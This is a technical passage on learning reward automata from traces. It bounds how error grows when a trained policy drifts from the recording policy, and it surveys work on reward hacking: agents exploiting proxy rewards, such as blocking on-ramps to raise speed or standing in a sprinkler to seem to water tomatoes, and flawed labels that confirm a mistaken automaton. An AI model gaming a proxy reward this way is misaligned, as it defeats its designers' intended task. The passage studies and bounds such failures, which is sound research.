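Both properties matter because the learner compares futures to decide which histories belong to the same state. Suppose a randomly exploring agent completes a delivery in 30% of episodes when it has coffee and in 10% when it doesn't. The learner can tell these states apart by estimating each rate to within 10 percentage points, which takes about 265 visits to each state by Hoeffding's inequality. If the agent gets coffee in only one episode in ten, it needs about 2,650 episodes. If the rates also differ by 2 points instead of 20, it needs about 265,000 episodes.

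The learner merges histories only when their estimated futures are close. With enough data, this recovers the right states without searching through all small automata. This is consistent with the hardness results, because in the hard cases the futures can be so similar that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially.

In 2023, Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues extended this approach to data recorded under one fixed policy, so the trace distribution does not change. Their sample size also depends on how well the recorded episodes cover the situations an optimal policy would encounter. If the recording policy almost never picks up coffee, no analysis of its traces can reliably show what happens afterwards. In 2024, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues replaced the original measure of how much futures differ with one based on formal languages. This can reduce the number of episodes needed when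 simple patterns are enough to separate the states.

As Wu and colleagues point out, these methods reconstruct a model of the whole environment, whereas a task automaton only has to classify traces. The methods can therefore require a lot of data about parts of the environment that don't affect the task. In return, their guarantee covers the reward the learned policy will earn, while the Occam bound covers only the labels of traces from the policy that collected them.

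## Low error and the intended task

An automaton that ignores decorations needs only three states for the coffee errand: "start", "has coffee" and "done". It mislabels a trace only if the agent breaks a decoration and delivers coffee anyway, as in d c o or c d o. Suppose the policy used to record the traces usually avoids decorations, so that this happens in only 1 trace in 1,000. The automaton's error is then 0.1%, far below the 5% that a sample of 592 traces guarantees.

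The chance that 592 independent traces include no such delivery is 0.999⁵⁹², or about 55%. In that case the three-state automaton fits the whole sample, so a learner that looks for the fewest states returns an automaton with at most three states. This can't be the intended automaton, which needs four. The Occam theorem still holds, because it limits how often the learned automaton is wrong, whichever rules it gets wrong.

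Suppose the designer uses this automaton to reward an agent, and the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office crosses a decoration. Agents usually discount later rewards, so the shortest route earns the most. The trained agent breaks the decoration in every episode and the automaton accepts every episode, so the automaton's error under the new policy is 100%.

### Finding the rare trace

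It takes 4,603 traces to have a 99% chance of recording at least one delivery with a broken decoration, and one such trace may not be enough. If it is c d o, the learner can still return the three-state automaton that L* proposed for the errand, in which a decoration leads back to "start". An agent trained on that automaton carries its coffee around the decorations but may break them on the way to the coffee machine. Ruling out this automaton requires a trace such as d c o.

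The user could instead lower ε below 0.001, so that the Occam theorem excludes the automaton that ignores decorations. For four-state tables this takes about 29,600 traces, compared with 4,603 for one known fault, because the theorem covers every table with an error of 0.1% or more.

If the user already suspects the fault, staging the trace takes much less work. The user steers the agent over a decoration, lets it deliver the coffee, and records the label. Staged traces don't count towards m, but the user can add them to the sample without weakening the bound, because the theorem covers every automaton in the class that fits the m random traces, including any that also fit the staged ones. Staging only works for rules that somebody thinks to test.

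### How much the error can grow

Let D be the trace distribution of the recording policy and D′ that of the new policy. Let C be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) over all traces x. The error under D′ is the total probability that D′ gives to the mislabelled traces. For each of them this is at most C times its probability under D, so

error under D′ ≤ C × error under D.

The agent that always crosses the decoration produces only traces whose total probability under D is 1/1,000, so C is at least 1,000. An error of 0.1% under D can therefore become 100% under D′, as it does here. If D′ produces some trace that D never does, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

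The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so C depends only on how often each policy takes each action. Suppose the recording policy again has four actions and explores on 10% of its steps, so it takes its usual action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The new policy is deterministic and its episodes last ten steps. Each step where it takes the recording policy's usual action multiplies the ratio by 1/0.925, and each step where it takes a different action multiplies it by 40.

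| Steps that depart from the usual action | C is at most | Traces for 5% error under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | about 1,300 |
| 1 | 81 | about 48,000 |
| 2 | 2,990 | about 1.8 million |
| 3 | 110,000 | about 65 million |

These figures are for four-state tables. The true C may be smaller, because several routes through the office can produce the same trace of events.

The inequality holds for every new policy simultaneously, so the user can train the agent first and then work out C for the resulting policy. This does not increase the failure probability δ, even though the agent's training depended on the learned automaton.

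### What the agent loses

A large error is a problem only if it makes the agent behave worse. Suppose the true return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy's expected return is its success rate. We then compare the best policy for the true task with the policy whose runs the automaton accepts most often, which the agent learns if training works perfectly.

1. The automaton accepts the traces of the best policy at least as often as that policy succeeds, minus the probability that it wrongly rejects one of the policy's successes.
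2. The automaton accepts the agent's traces at least as often as those of the best policy, because the agent has maximised acceptance.
3. The agent succeeds at least as often as the automaton accepts its traces, minus the probability that the automaton wrongly accepts one of the agent's failures.

Together these steps give

loss in success rate ≤ P(wrong rejection, best policy) + P(wrong acceptance, agent).

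If C₁ and C₂ are the probability ratios for the best policy and the agent, the loss is at most (C₁ + C₂) times the error under D.

The automaton that ignores decorations accepts every proper delivery, so the probability of a wrong rejection is zero. The probability of a wrong acceptance is 1. If the office has a route that avoids the decorations, the agent's success rate is 0% when it could have been 100%.

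Low error is enough if the recording policy already produces the relevant traces at similar rates. If the best policy and the agent each depart from the recorder's usual action on only one of ten steps, keeping the loss below 5 percentage points requires an error of about 0.03%, which takes about 95,000 traces. An automaton that only labels further episodes of the recording policy has C = 1, so the ordinary 592 traces are enough.

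The bound assumes the worst case, in which the new policy concentrates on the traces that the automaton misclassifies. Training pushes the agent in this direction, because an agent that maximises acceptance will choose a wrongly accepted trace over a proper success if the wrongly accepted one is shorter or easier.

### Rewards that agree until the agent optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this pattern to define reward hacking. They call a stand-in reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

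One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is high average speed. In ordinary traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But a policy trained on average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway go faster while cars on the ramps never arrive.

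Their main theorem limits the damage. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each gain relative to that policy. Then

(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy return) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, minus 1. It can't exceed C − 1. The theorem requires that the base policy has some chance of doing everything that the new policy does.

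In the errand example, the success rate can fall to zero even when the automaton's verdicts correlate highly with the true labels. Suppose a whole episode counts as a single decision, and that 30% of recorded traces are proper deliveries and 0.1% are deliveries with a broken decoration. The automaton that ignores decorations then gives verdicts that have a correlation of 0.998 with the true labels. For an agent that produces only deliveries with a broken decoration, χ² is 999. The theorem allows the success rate to fall by 30 percentage points, and it does fall by that much, from 30% to zero.

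For an agent that delivers properly in 90% of episodes and otherwise fails in the usual ways, χ² is only 1.7. The theorem guarantees a gain of about 56 points, and the actual gain is 60. The two cases have the same automaton and correlation, and differ only in the distance from the recorded behaviour.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalizing changes in the action probabilities at each state with penalizing changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using χ² for both penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

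| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did worse than the base policy in all four environments. With the action penalty, it still failed to improve on the base policy in two of them. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Small differences in action probabilities multiply over an episode, as they do in C. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based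 on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

These are good results for the occupancy penalty, but they have two limitations for someone learning a task automaton. First, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer can't observe true reward. The occupancy penalty did also do well over a fairly wide range of strengths. Second, none of the proxies was a learned automaton, though the theorem still applies to one because it makes no assumption about where the proxy came from.

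### Mistakes that come late

Training the agent better doesn't correct an error in the automaton. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for any given reward machine with discounted rewards. The number of samples depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions in the environment. But the policy is near-optimal only for the machine that the agent was given. If that machine ignores decorations, the guarantee covers a policy that delivers coffee quickly, even if it breaks decorations on the way.

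Their proof does show that some mistakes in the machine are harmless. It relies on uniform continuity, which here means that the first H steps of an episode determine its return to within ε. Suppose rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and a machine gives a reward of 1 once, for a delivery. If two such machines agree on the first 44 steps of every trace, every policy's returns under the two differ by at most 0.01.

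For example, in the errand with a 100-symbol deadline, a learner that has seen only shorter episodes returns the four-state automaton, which has no deadline. That automaton is wrong only about late deliveries, which are worth less than 0.00003 to the agent. But the mistake about decorations can affect the third symbol of a trace, so discounting does not protect against it.

Some objectives have no such cut-off. A condition such as "the agent never breaks a decoration" can fail after any number of steps. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that objectives written in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on infinite sequences of events, are not PAC-learnable in general.

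### When the automaton is exactly right

If an automaton labels every possible trace correctly, its error is zero under every policy and C no longer matters. A finite set of traces can establish that the automaton is correct on all of them, because if two DFAs with at most n states each disagree on any trace, they also disagree on one of at most 2n − 2 symbols.

The proof starts by sorting the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Neither group is empty, since otherwise both automata would give every trace the same label. Each round then separates two states in the same group if some symbol leads them to different groups. After k rounds, any two states that a trace of at most k symbols can tell apart are in different groups. Each round either adds at least one group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will.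 There can be at most 2n groups, so at most 2n − 2 rounds add any. Any two states that can be told apart, including the two starting states, are therefore told apart by a trace of at most 2n − 2 symbols.

For the errand, n = 4, so the critical length is six, and there are 4⁶ = 4,096 traces of that length. If the user can produce all of them and record a label after every symbol, only one four-state behaviour fits the results.

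The Occam bound can give the same guarantee with random traces. Suppose D is uniform over the six-symbol traces, and a mistake after any symbol counts as an error for the whole trace. Any wrong automaton then has an error of at least 1/4,096. Setting ε just below this value gives a sample size of about 121,000 traces.

But the Occam bound requires more traces than necessary here. By the union bound, about 53,000 random traces will include all 4,096 with 99% probability, leaving nothing to infer. The table gives the same comparison for other sizes, again with four symbols.

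| States | Critical length | Traces if the user can choose them | Random traces that include them all | Random traces by the Occam bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 119 | 185 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | about 2,600 | about 5,100 |
| 4 | 6 | 4,096 | about 53,000 | about 121,000 |
| 5 | 8 | 65,536 | about 1.03 million | about 2.64 million |

The Occam bound is useful because it allows some error, which keeps the number of traces needed from growing exponentially with n. If no error were allowed, the bound would have no advantage over listing every trace.

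Chen, Ma and Li (2025) use the limit of 2n − 2 in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* to study when a learner trained on short inputs is right about inputs of any length. Their learner receives every labelled string up to some length and returns a consistent hypothesis of the lowest complexity. For DFAs, this is an automaton with the fewest states, and strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough to recover any n-state target exactly.

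Chen and colleagues also prove that no other learner can succeed with shorter strings in the worst case. If two candidate automata agree on all strings up to some length, a learner that has seen only those strings cannot tell them apart, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing the automaton with the fewest states is therefore optimal by this measure, though they set aside the time needed to find it.

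The learner also needs a limit on the number of states to determine when it has finished. Without one, some larger automaton always fits the recorded strings too, because it can match the smaller one on every string up to the longest recorded length and differ on longer strings. The 200-state deadline automaton copies the four-state one in this way. To allow for any automaton with up to 200 states, a user would have to record every trace of up to 398 symbols, and there are more than 10²³⁹ of those.

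Checking the traces up to the critical length is enough to decide whether two DFAs accept the same strings. Chen and colleagues show that no program can compute how long the strings need to be for context-free grammars, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets. This is because no program can decide whether two such grammars describe the same strings.

### Traces that the environment never produces

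An agent can only record traces that its environment allows. Suppose that in the training environment the agent has to pass the coffee machine to reach the office, and always picks up coffee on the way. The trace o, in which it reaches the office without coffee, never occurs. An automaton can then label every possible trace correctly without a "has coffee" state, by accepting at the first o unless the agent has broken a decoration. This automaton has three states, fewer than the intended one, so a fewest-state learner will never return the intended automaton, however many traces it is given.

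This does no harm in the training office, because no policy there can produce a trace on which the two automata disagree. But if the designer moves the automaton to an office with a direct route, an agent trained with it may skip the coffee machine. The resulting traces had zero probability during recording, so C is infinite. Collecting more data in the first office doesn't help, so the user has to record traces in the second office or add the missing ones by hand.

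The convergence theorem of Xu and colleagues for JIRP has the same limitation, since it covers only event sequences that the environment can produce. Toro Icarte and colleagues deliberately make the machine capture how the environment behaves. They call a reward machine perfect if its current state, together with the latest observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would.

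In the cookie domain, the perfect machine has four states. After the agent presses the button and finds one of the two possible rooms empty, the machine moves to the state for "cookie in the other room". This transition helps the agent remember where to go, but it reflects the building's layout rather than the task of eating cookies. It would be wrong in a building with a third possible room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that perfect machines score best on their learning criterion as the number and length of the traces go to infinity, provided the recording policy always has at least a fixed positive chance of taking each action. A careful policy that never steps on decorations doesn't meet this condition.

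### Machines with the same optimal policies

So far, the learner has received a label for each trace. In inverse reinforcement learning, it receives only examples of a competent agent's behaviour and must infer the reward from them. Behaviour can't fully determine the reward. For example, a machine that gives a reward of 2 for each delivery instead of 1 has the same optimal policies, but it assigns the wrong reward to every successful trace. Low error on rewards is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, and it isn't always sufficient either.

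In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out what behaviour does determine about the task. Their learner knows the environment, which event occurs in each of its states, and the agent's action probabilities after every sequence of events up to some length. It does not observe the rewards or the reward machine's states. The agent is optimal for reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, so its probabilities reveal more than its most likely action.

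If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must leave the machine in different states. The method turns each such pair of histories into a condition for a SAT solver, which looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all these conditions. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then fills in the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same behaviour after every history in the given environment. They prove that the method finds a machine policy-equivalent to the true one if the learner sees histories up to length

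|S| · u²,

where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. The proof runs the true and the learned machine side by side. Together with the environment they have at most |S| · u² combined states, so any longer history must visit one of them twice. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combined state and provides the same evidence.

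Much shorter histories can be enough in practice. In one experiment, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid. The theorem specifies histories of length 256, but length 6 was enough. The solver found six solutions, which were all the same machine with its states named differently.

Another experiment closely resembles the errand with its decorations. A robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions do not affect its reward, so the optimal policy acts completely at random. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the history "a, then b" from "a, then d, then b".

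More than 1,000 machines with up to four states were consistent with the robot's behaviour. When limited to three states, the method returned a machine smaller than the true one. Longer histories wouldn't separate success from failure here, because the robot behaves identically after both. An agent trained on a policy-equivalent machine still behaves correctly in the same environment, but a user can't rely on that machine to determine whether an episode broke the rule. Labelled traces don't have this weakness, because each label records the outcome directly.

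These guarantees assume that the learner knows the action probabilities exactly. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), adds both a robotic arm with continuous positions and data from mouse experiments.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also drop the assumption that the learner knows which events occur where. The learner sees only sequences of environment states and the agent's action probabilities, and has to find both the machine and each state's event. The sufficient length is still |S| · u².

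In one task, a warehouse robot repeatedly carries items from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. The method recovered the true machine from histories of length 9 and grouped the cells correctly, with a separate label for the danger zone. So a rule about what to avoid can be learned from behaviour alone. This probably worked because the task never ends, so a robot that still has deliveries to make behaves differently from one that has lost its chance of reward. The block-stacking robot, by contrast, had nothing left to do whether it had finished its task or lost its chance of reward.

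The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the 2026 method can also choose which ones to examine. It keeps a set of candidate machines and looks for pairs of histories that about half the candidates send to the same state and the rest send to different states. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the candidates that send both to the same state are wrong. In the warehouse, the search started from more than 150,000 candidates and kept 10,000. When it compared 100 candidates at a time, it reached the true machine in all 15 trials by length 12. With randomly chosen pairs, it had made no useful progress by length 20.

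On the patrol task, the exhaustive method stored about 414 million pairs of histories at length 9. The selective method stored about 292,000 at length 13 and took half as long. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation and not a finished tool, because it still requires a finite set of environment states and exact knowledge of the agent's policy.

### Labels that record the wrong reward

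The Occam theorem assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose the designer wants the decorations left intact, but the program that labels the traces checks only whether the coffee arrived. It marks d c o and c d o as successes. The automaton that ignores decorations then matches the labels exactly, and it passes any test on fresh traces labeled by the same program.

The probability that an automaton disagrees with the designer's intention is at most the probability that it disagrees with the label plus the probability that the label disagrees with the intention. The Occam bound limits only the first term. If the flaw affects 1 recorded trace in 1,000, the second term is 0.1%, the same figure as when the rare traces were missing from the sample. In that case, 4,603 traces would probably have revealed the problem, but here the rare traces have the wrong labels, so they appear to confirm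 the mistake.

Random label noise can often be detected because no small automaton fits the sample. A consistent flaw in the reward can't be detected this way, and it can even make the automaton smaller, as it does here. In the tomato-watering environment that Laidlaw and colleagues used, for example, the robot should water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A learner that fits traces labelled by this proxy would have to count standing in the sprinkler as a success.

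Only a comparison with the designer's intention can reveal the flaw. Checking the labels of randomly recorded traces by hand is slow, because it takes 4,603 checks to have a 99% chance of finding a flaw that affects 1 trace in 1,000. Reading the whole table of a small automaton is quicker. With three states and four symbols, the table has 12 transitions, and the designer can see that no transition for a decoration changes the state.

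The designer can also watch the trained agent before relying on it. If the flaw makes the task easier, training makes the rare trace common. For example, the agent that crosses the decoration on every delivery breaks one in the first episode the designer watches.
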